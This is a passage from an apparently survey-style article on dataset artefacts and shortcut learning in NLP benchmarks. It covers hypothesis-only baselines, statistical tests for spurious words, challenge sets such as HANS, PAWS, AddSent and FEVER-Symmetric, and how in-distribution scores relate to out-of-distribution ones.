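| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

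*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported that a model given only the hypothesis did significantly better than always predicting the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

Gururangan and colleagues then called a test example "easy" if fastText labelled it correctly and "hard" if not. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the examples one model gets wrong include many that are ambiguous or mislabelled, as in adversarial filtering. The 72.7% score is also far above chance.

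### Testing every word

A baseline can succeed without revealing which clue it used, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes. To find individual words that act as clues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label co-occur with how often they would if they were unrelated. When the labels are equally common, PMI ranks words for a given label by the share of their occurrences that have that label. A word that occurs once therefore gets the highest possible value for its label, unless the researcher adjusts the counts or excludes rare words.

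Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this ranking with a significance test. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With three labels, each would then occur in a third of the examples that contain the word. Let n be the number of examples with the word, p̂ the share that have the label in question, and p₀ the share expected under the assumption. The test statistic is

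z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose a word occurs in 400 hypotheses and 220 of them are contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.55 and p₀ is 1/3, so

z = (0.55 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 400) = 0.217 / 0.0236 ≈ 9.2

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words from SNLI at a significance level of 0.01. With so many tests, some words would look significant by chance, so they divided that level by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction). This raises the threshold for z to about 5.

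| Occurrences | Contradictions | Share | z | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | 55% | 2.9 | No |
| 400 | 220 | 55% | 9.2 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 14,400 | 36% | 11.3 | Yes |

PMI would rank the first two words equally and the third word far below them. The test flags the third word because, in so large a sample, a rate of 36% is very unlikely to occur by chance if the true rate is one third. It therefore found many more artefacts than PMI had, including very common words. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, perhaps because they introduce purposes.

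However, z measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not its size. A model might gain almost nothing from a high-z word with a 36% share. Gardner and colleagues therefore tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it single words as input. Words with a high z for a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z. This suggests that the model had learned the associations, though the effect on ordinary sentences could be quite different because one-word inputs are so unlike the training data.

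They also explain why collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and a writer starts with unbiased examples but discards a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining examples with "amazing", the share of positive ones is 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.5, that share is about 67% however many examples the writer produces, though the bias is easier to detect in a larger dataset.

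### Can a word legitimately predict the label?

By this definition, "amazing" is an artefact in film reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word predicts praise there, and that a system built only to classify reviews should use it. They argue that a test of understanding should not reward relying on it, because "amazing" can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Take the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive label. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

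He then works out what it would take for no word to predict the label, using a small grammar that generates sentences of this kind. Three conditions have to hold:

1. Each food gets equal shares of praise and criticism.
2. Negation ("wasn't") is as common in positive sentences as in negative ones.
3. Favourable adjectives are as common in negative sentences as in positive ones.

The second and third conditions can both hold only if half of all sentences are negated. Half of the praise would then have to take forms such as "the pizza wasn't disappointing", which is not how people write reviews. Even in such a dataset, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the label. So a word can affect the label without predicting it, and the reverse is also possible.

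Gardner and colleagues found a similar case when they applied their test to sentences in which a phrase could attach to a verb or a noun. The test flagged "have" followed by "of". They acknowledge that this is not an artefact, because English grammar almost never lets "of" attach to "have".

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the distinction into two probabilities:

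- **Probability of necessity:** among examples that have the feature and the label, how often would replacing the feature change the label?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** among examples that have neither, how often would adding the feature produce the label?

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency. If we delete it from "The differential will not grow", we can no longer tell whether the premise contradicts the hypothesis, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis seldom creates a contradiction. A model should therefore use "not", but only together with the rest of the sentence.

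Negation in crowdsourced NLI data is partly a legitimate feature, because it affects meaning, and partly an artefact, because the workers overused it. Counting words and labels cannot separate the two. It can identify possible artefacts, but someone who knows the task has to judge them.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of an answer, such as its length and its number of negation words, without the question. It distinguished true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the most useful clue, but they acknowledge that the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. In HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and made-up answers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.973. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the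 accurate ones 2.3. Unlike negation, length has no such connection with truth, so this difference is a much clearer artefact.

### What a partial-input baseline cannot show

A dataset can contain artefacts even when a baseline given only part of each input fails. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Other combinations worked the same way, so neither word alone indicated the label. A model given both sentences could score 100% by learning the code, but a model given only one of them could not use it.

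They looked for a natural equivalent by giving a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. This raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%, which cut its errors by 15%. In one example the model had previously got wrong, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model now chose contradiction, probably because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling. Some of the gain may not come from artefacts, because the last noun is also part of the evidence. For example, a premise that ends in "train" gives some real support to a hypothesis about toys.

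Even when a baseline succeeds with only part of the input, a model given the full input may not be relying on the same artefacts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by keeping the hypothesis and rewriting the premise so that the correct label changed. They started from examples that a simple model, in most cases one without the premise, could already label correctly. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the new one puts her on an ox in the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still answer contradiction and be wrong.

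A RoBERTa model trained on the unedited data scored 73% on 300 rewritten SNLI examples, so it was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The model had scored 91% on SNLI's ordinary test set, so clues in the hypothesis may still have affected some of its answers. The paper's title, "Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't", is therefore stronger than this result supports.

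### Answering from the choices alone

The equivalent baseline for multiple-choice tests shows a model the answer options without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 large language models this way, using questions from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. When the question was included, it improved accuracy in either 25 or 27 combinations (the paper gives both figures).

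To find out how the models did it, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC and sorted them by strategy. Older classifiers could not produce such traces.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Only one option is a well-known truth |
| Eliminating | Spiders do not eat grass, so that option is wrong |
| Noticing patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
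| Inferring the question | The options suggest a question about reliable results |
| Shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

A sixth category covered traces that did not support the chosen answer. A second researcher independently labelled 20 traces, with 93% agreement. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones.

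The researchers conclude that it is often not a flaw if a model can answer correctly from the choices alone, because ruling out false statements about spiders, for example, takes knowledge of spiders. That is reasonable for a test of scientific knowledge, but not for a reading test, which is meant to make the model use the passage.

The traces are also uncertain evidence of how a model reached its answer. They passed some checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace over 90% of the time, and traces mentioned planted clues. But the researchers could not rule out that a model that had seen ARC in training might reconstruct a question from memory and present this as inference. Patterns are also hard to distinguish from shallow cues. One model picked a car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen, and the paper calls this shallow.

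### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses inferred questions to check for shortcuts automatically. Three leading models answer from the choices alone and guess the missing question, and another model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. BenchMarker reports a shortcut if the models choose the right answer but infer the wrong question. A majority vote settles disagreements.

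The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with a human annotator on 82% of 271 questions. Labelling every question as sound would have matched the annotator on 64%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The annotator judged only whether the two questions matched, which does not account for lucky guesses. If a test has four options per question and no clues, and three models guess independently, at least two of them will be right on 10/64, or about 16%, of the questions. The figure could reach 25% if the models all guess alike. They will seldom have inferred those questions correctly, so the rule will report shortcuts that do not exist. The paper's audit of 12 benchmarks found shortcuts in 21% of a benchmark it calls ScholarIQA, apparently meaning Social IQA. Without an estimate of how often the models guessed correctly by luck, it is hard to tell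 how much of that 21% reflects real clues.

BenchMarker also searches the web for each question and checks it against 19 rules for writing exams. It found 47% of TruthfulQA online. This is probably an underestimate, because the search missed many questions that annotators could find by hand. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two of the rules.

### "Not enough information" as a clue

In fact verification, a model receives a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. To create examples labelled insufficient, a dataset builder has to choose evidence that does not settle the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) shows that this choice can create an artefact. A baseline that saw only the claim would miss it, because the artefact is in the evidence.

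One method is to build the examples labelled "insufficient evidence" in several ways, train a model on one version and test it on another, while keeping the supported and refuted examples comparable. When a fixed marker replaced the missing evidence, a DeBERTa model learned to identify insufficient examples perfectly, but its F1 score for that label (a combined measure of missed examples and false alarms) was zero on examples with relevant but inconclusive evidence.

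Some evidence meant to be inconclusive might actually settle the claim, so two annotators checked 250 candidates and rejected 10.8%. The table shows how many of 54 approved test examples each model correctly classified as having insufficient evidence.

| Insufficient evidence in training | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Passages that share many words with the claim | 69.1% |
| Inconclusive sentences from a cited paper | 67.9% |
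| Unrelated passages | 21.6% |
| A fixed marker | 0% |

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed marker is deliberately extreme. A dataset builder would more plausibly use unrelated passages as a shortcut. A model trained on these passages learns mainly to detect a change of topic, and it usually labels on-topic evidence as support. With only 54 examples, the difference between the top two rows is not meaningful, but the gap between them and the third row is far too large to be chance.

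### Does the model use the clue?

A model may not use a clue that is present in the data, and the best way to check is to change the clue while keeping the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a clue to another place in the record of the agent's work and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from moving the clue.

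Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search for clues and this check:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs each pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
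3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern and preserve the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly after the edits, the program counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

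In MultiNLI, "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains the word. If a third of the hypotheses without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of those with it would be. The ratio is a property of the dataset, so it doesn't depend on which classifier is trained on it.

The edits showed that BERT used nine of ten patterns that had passed the statistical tests, while RoBERTa used six, although both were trained on the same data. The patterns associated with contradiction did not affect RoBERTa. On sentiment analysis, neither the edits nor the earlier screening confirmed that the classifier used any of the patterns.

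When an example contains several patterns, the program removes them together by default. A fall in probability could then count as evidence for a pattern that had no effect, when removing another pattern caused the fall. Removing one pattern at a time would solve this, and Ravuru and Srivastava did so in a stricter version for online comments, but not for NLI. The count of nine may therefore be too high.

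## How are test sets built to break an artefact?

Researchers can test whether a model relies on an artefact by building a challenge set, a test set that isolates one suspected weakness. They choose or write examples in which the artefact points to the wrong answer, so a model that relies on it will fail. Many challenge sets keep the clue and change the correct label, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava's edits remove the clue without changing the label.

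### Selecting hard examples

The easiest method is to select from existing examples. SNLI-hard, for instance, consists of the SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong.

Only some of these examples contain a clue that points to the wrong label. *HypoNLI* (2020) starts with word patterns that predict a label and selects the test examples whose label contradicts the pattern. These could include an entailed hypothesis that contains "not". This set tests more clearly whether a model relies on those patterns, but it misses any pattern that nobody has listed.

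Both methods leave the text unchanged, so the sentences are as natural as those in the rest of the dataset.

### HANS: sentences from templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models were using three simple heuristics based on shared words. They built the HANS test set, which contains many sentence pairs on which these heuristics fail.

| Heuristic | What it assumes | A pair on which it fails |
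|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any run of adjacent words in it | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

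MultiNLI's training set favours these heuristics. It has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by learning a separate shortcut about negation, and still keep the overlap heuristic.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for sentence pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and five for pairs where it gives the wrong one. A program then filled each template with 1,000 different combinations of words, making 30,000 pairs in all. They chose the vocabulary to avoid absurd sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student. Each verb also occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI in every construction the test requires, so a model trained on that data has had a chance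 to learn how the verb is used.

Half the pairs in HANS are labelled entailment and half non-entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Four models trained on MultiNLI came close to doing this. They labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, but in most cases fewer than 10% of the others. BERT, the best of them on lexical overlap, scored 39% on non-entailed pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

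Some of these sentences are hard for people too. On a sample from HANS, crowdworkers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. In another study, crowdworkers scored 92% on MultiNLI. But the crowdworkers tested on HANS did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas nearly all the models' errors were on non-entailed pairs. Odd or difficult sentences alone would not explain that imbalance.

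Later models did better. *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) reports 78.2% for RoBERTa-large. If the model got every entailed pair right, it got only 56% of the others right.

A model's confidence gives little warning of these failures. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* used low confidence to identify challenge examples, but this failed completely when a shortcut had made the model overconfident. Looking for improbable text worked slightly better, but repeated words make a text more predictable to a language model, so an unusual text can look more ordinary than it is.

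### PAWS: the same words in a different order

Word overlap can also mislead models for paraphrase identification. QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, has about 1,000 pairs in which both questions contain exactly the same words, and only 20% of these are not paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made many more such pairs as follows:

1. Label each word or phrase in a sentence with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation.
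2. Keep the sequence of labels and refill it with the same words in a different order. "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York".
3. Score the new sentences with a language model. Keep the best one if its log-likelihood is no more than 3 below the original's.
4. Have annotators correct or reject sentences that are ungrammatical or make no sense.
5. Have five annotators judge whether the two sentences are paraphrases. Keep the pair if at least four agree.

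Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable candidate. Most of the swapped pairs were not paraphrases, so for Wikipedia sentences Zhang and colleagues also made paraphrases by translating text into German and back. They then paired swapped sentences whose meaning had changed with back-translations of the same originals. A faithful back-translation keeps the original meaning, so these pairs are also non-paraphrases, but with small differences in wording. A model therefore cannot identify non-paraphrases just by checking that the words match exactly.

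In the Wikipedia part of PAWS, 44.2% of pairs are paraphrases. The Quora part (PAWS-QQP) has no back-translations, and only 31.3% of its pairs are paraphrases. If the PAWS-QQP test pairs have the same proportion of paraphrases, a model that always answers "no" would score about 69%, and one that always answers "yes" would score about 31%.

BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on PAWS-QQP, so it was treating nearly every PAWS-QQP pair as a paraphrase. The RoBERTa-large model in *How to Select One Among All?* scored 43.3% on PAWS-QQP. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to BERT's training data, its PAWS-QQP score rose to 85.0% and its QQP score did not change. The score of a much simpler model, which uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, rose from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT was evidently capable of using word order, but it could score well on QQP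 without doing so.

After that extra training, PAWS-QQP is an in-distribution test for BERT, so the Wikipedia part of PAWS is a better check of what a model has learned from the Quora pairs. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on DIIN, another model of the time, and measured the area under its precision–recall curve (100% for perfect ranking). On the Wikipedia pairs, DIIN scored 46.0% without any PAWS training, 70.5% after training on the Quora part and 92.9% after training on the Wikipedia part. Some of what it learned from the Quora pairs carried over, but much of the gain depended on training and testing on pairs from the same source.

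### AddSent: a distracting sentence

A reading-comprehension model may look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question and pick out a name or date of the right type. AddSent, from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), adds a sentence that would mislead such a model. Suppose the question is "Which city did Maria Keller move to in 1880?" and the answer is Prague. Following the steps described in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), a program does this:

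1. It changes names and other key words in the question: "Which city did Anna Weber move to in 1881?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type, such as Chicago.
3. It combines the two into a statement: "Anna Weber moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

The program adds this statement to the passage. The correct answer is still Prague, because the statement is about someone else. Four systems tested in 2017 had F1 scores between 27.3 and 34.3 on such passages. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

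A variant called AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and replaces them one at a time, using the model's probabilities to find the most damaging combination. AddAny is therefore an adversarial attack of the kind described earlier. AddSent needs much less access to the model because the suspected shortcut already determines what the sentence should look like.

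### Counterfactual data and contrast sets

People can also edit an existing example so that its correct label changes but most of the text stays the same. Li and colleagues describe how Kaushik and colleagues did this in 2020 with film reviews and NLI pairs. The edited examples are called counterfactual data. Suppose most reviews of documentaries in the training data are positive. An editor could change "a gripping documentary about glaciers" to "a tedious documentary about glaciers". A model that relies on the word "documentary" will label both reviews positive and get the edited one wrong.

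Contrast sets use the same idea but score related examples together. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed them in 2020 and had experts write them for ten datasets. Gupta and colleagues report that an expert can write about 1,000 examples in a week.

Let G be the collection of contrast sets and g one of them. Contrast-set consistency is the share of sets in which the model f gets every example right:

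consistency = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} Π_{(x,y)∈g} 1[f(x) = y]

Consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, is stricter than accuracy because a single error fails the whole set. If a model gets each example right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the examples right in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of sets of four. But its errors may not be independent, so the same accuracy can produce different levels of consistency. With 100 sets of four, 90% accuracy means 40 errors. Consistency is 90% if those errors fill ten sets, and 60% if each is in a different set.

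Accuracy and consistency differ most for a model that relies on a feature the edits don't change. It gives the same answer to both examples in a pair with opposite labels, so its accuracy is 50%, but its consistency is zero because it never gets both right.

Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. If errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy is consistent on 81% of pairs but only 35% of sets of ten, so consistency is hard to compare across datasets.

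### FEVER-Symmetric: four pairs from one

FEVER is a fact-verification dataset in which people wrote claims and matched them with evidence from Wikipedia. The claims themselves contain many clues to the correct label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that, on examples labelled "supported" or "refuted", a RoBERTa model that saw only the claim reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for one that also saw the evidence.

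*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced FEVER-Symmetric, a test set built so that a model can't predict the label from the claim alone. Suppose the original claim is "Ingrid Dahl never lived abroad", and the evidence refutes it by describing her years in France. The test builder writes a second claim that this evidence supports, then a second piece of evidence that supports the original claim and refutes the new one. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, with each claim supported once and refuted once.

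| | "Dahl moved to France in 1951 and lived there for nine years." | "Dahl lived in Norway all her life." |
|---|---|---|
| "Ingrid Dahl never lived abroad." | Refuted | Supported |
| "Ingrid Dahl lived in France." | Supported | Refuted |

A claim-only model gives the same answer to both pairs in a row, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. The word "never" might predict "refuted" in FEVER, but here it appears once with each label. A model that sees only the evidence also scores 50%, because each column has one of each label. So does a model that ignores the evidence and answers from what it remembers about the person. A model trained on FEVER's three labels can do worse than 50%, because "not enough information" is never correct here.

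*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that BERT's accuracy fell from 85.6% on FEVER's development set to 55.1% on FEVER-Symmetric. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained BERT together with a claim-only model, so that BERT gained less from learning to predict labels from the claim alone. This raised its score on the symmetric set by 9.8 points, to about 66%, still far below its score on ordinary FEVER.

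FEVER-Symmetric gives the model only single-sentence evidence, whereas the full FEVER task requires it to search Wikipedia for evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* therefore recommends using both tests. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) points out that rewriting the evidence resembles updating a Wikipedia article, so FEVER-Symmetric also tests whether a model changes its verdict when its source changes. VitaminC, a later dataset described in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), addresses this directly with pairs of similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it.

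### Which sets are still hard?

Most of these results are from 2017 to 2021 and are now dated. Gupta and colleagues tested newer models, with up to 13 billion parameters, in their audit of common test sets. The table gives the best score on each challenge set among models that scored at least 85% in distribution, so the model can differ from row to row. The last column is that model's in-distribution score minus its challenge-set score, in points. A negative number means the model did better on the challenge set.

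| Challenge set | Task | Best score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | NLI | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | NLI | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | NLI | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | NLI | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Counterfactual SNLI | NLI | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| AddSent | Reading comprehension | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BoolQ contrast set | Yes-or-no questions | 79.3 | 9.9 |
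| Counterfactual IMDb | Sentiment | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| IMDb contrast set, edited reviews | Sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |

These are the best results, so a typical model did worse. The sentiment sets and the lexical overlap cases in HANS are largely solved, but the narrower heuristics are not. On the subsequence pairs, a model could score 70.3% by getting every entailed pair right and only about 41% of the rest. The best score on PAWS-QQP was below the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "no".

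The paper also gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake. The three parts are the same size, so the overall score cannot exceed the average of the three best scores, about 80%.

No FEVER model appears in that list, but the 13-billion-parameter OPT model scored 78.8% on FEVER and 74.5% and 79.6% on two versions of FEVER-Symmetric. This drop is much smaller than BERT's, but Gupta and colleagues chose this model because it had the smallest drop of the 19 they trained.

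For contrast sets, they used Flan-T5-11B, which had been trained on data from all but one of the datasets. Its consistency was well below its score on the original examples. Part of this gap arises because getting a whole set right is harder than getting one example right, even if the edits add no difficulty. The comparison with 2020 is more informative. Consistency had risen a lot on four datasets, including IMDb, but on BoolQ and DROP, two reading-comprehension datasets, the score on the original examples had risen without a comparable rise in consistency. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not improve consistency on any dataset.

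Gupta and colleagues also used CheckList, a collection of simple tests of individual skills, such as handling negation or recognising synonyms. All their QQP models were at least 89% accurate on QQP itself, but none exceeded 95% on even half of the 53 tests. On seven of the tests, no model exceeded 60%.

The study leaves out very large and commercial models, so these scores do not measure what today's leading models can do.

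### Repairs can create new clues

Data that breaks one artefact can contain others, which matters most when developers train models on it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on a separate set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", so it had not only memorised templates. But when they left some kinds of example out of training, BERT scored 0% on entailed pairs with a passive premise. The training data still had many passive premises without entailment, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

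*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* points out similar problems with AddSent. A model trained on AddSent examples can learn to ignore the last sentence, where the distractor always appears, or to avoid a fixed list of fake answers. It would then pass the test without having learned to match the question to the right person. To prevent this, the paper varies where the distractor appears and which fake answers it uses.

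Human editors can also leave clues. If they usually reverse a review's sentiment by inserting "not", the edited reviews will have an artefact much like the one in SNLI. Examples written by language models can have artefacts too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers succeed on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing habits.

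Even a carefully balanced set leaves some features unbalanced. FEVER-Symmetric balances the claims and the evidence separately, but not the relation between them. In the example above, "Ingrid Dahl lived in France" shares the word "France" with the evidence that supports it but not with the evidence that refutes it. A model could get both pairs right by counting shared words.

### Can a dataset be fully balanced?

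Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing word overlap too, and then each new clue as it turns up, will ultimately fail. More powerful models can exploit ever smaller correlations, so balancing every single word is not enough.

Balancing a dataset until nothing in the text predicted the label would leave nothing to learn. In a dataset of four short reviews, "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. The words "good", "bad" and "not" each appear once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. The phrase "not good" still predicts a negative label, as it should. Balancing phrases as well would require "not good" to be positive half the time, perhaps in longer reviews that go on to say "but great", and then the longer phrases would predict the label.

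Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing removes useful knowledge about the world. A reader who learns that someone went to a restaurant reasonably assumes they ate there, unless the text suggests otherwise. A dataset in which half of restaurant visitors ate nothing would teach a model not to assume this. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models more context, letting them decline to answer, and training them on few or no examples of the task.

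This is a strong argument against trying to remove every correlation from training data, but a test builder only has to break the shortcuts a model can learn from its training data. A correlation in a test set helps a model only if the model has already learned it. HANS is full of patterns that would reveal the label to a model trained on its templates, but a model trained only on MultiNLI could not have learned them. This reasoning is weaker for models trained on the web, which may have seen HANS or data made in the same way.

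Partial balancing can also help in training, as the improvement from PAWS showed. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, an NLI dataset they consider better made than SNLI and MultiNLI. The model's accuracy did not drop sharply on any part of HANS, on counterfactual SNLI or on SNLI-hard. However, it scored only 78.3% on WANLI, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

The evidence for training on fewer examples is less encouraging. Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a few NLI examples in its prompt instead of training it on a full dataset. It scored below 70% in distribution and still failed on most of the NLI challenge sets. Avoiding a large training set did not make this model robust, though a stronger model might do better.

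## Does success on one kind of test set predict success on another?

Models that do well on one OOD test set tend to do well on others, largely because some models are better at the task in general. Testers usually want to know whether, of two models with the same in-distribution score, the one that does better on HANS will also do better on tweets or misspelled text. The raw correlation between two sets of scores doesn't show this.

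### Better models do better almost everywhere

In-distribution and OOD scores often lie close to a straight line. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on four new test sets. They built the sets by closely following SQuAD's original procedure, changing only the source of the passages. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line based on SQuAD scores accounts for.

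| Source of the passages | Average F1 points lost | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

A slope of 1.36 means that a model one point ahead of another on SQuAD is, on average, 1.36 points ahead on the Amazon reviews. People lost only about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, so the new passages were not much harder in themselves.

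Scores on Reddit and Amazon will correlate with each other because both correlate with scores on SQuAD. The R² values correspond to correlations with SQuAD of about 0.95 and 0.94, so even if nothing else linked the two sets, their scores would correlate at 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.9.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar linear relationships between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets for many image tasks, with some exceptions. In one exception, models with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on samples from a new hospital.

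The line also depends on how people adapt a model to the task. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. It measured effective robustness, or how far a model's OOD score exceeds the score expected from the trend for fully fine-tuned models. Architecture and size made little difference, but models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, or none, were well above the trend. The best model with examples in its prompt did about as well on the other datasets as the best SQuAD model, although its SQuAD score was more than 10 points lower.

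### Where the line bends or reverses

Yuan and colleagues studied the same relation on BOSS by varying a model's size, training time, and numbers of training examples and trainable parameters. The relation was linear for sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the toxicity sets. In reading comprehension, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts before they learn the task.

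On NLI, OOD scores mostly fell and then rose as in-distribution scores improved. Yuan and colleagues think that models of middling ability learn to spot word overlap and that better ones learn to ignore it. However, for models trained on MultiNLI and tested on ANLI, all the scores lie between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so their fall and rise is weak evidence for a turning point in what the models learned.

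In one case, models that did better on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, did worse on AdvCivil, a test set made by editing those comments to fool models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that help on the original comments but fail on the edited ones.

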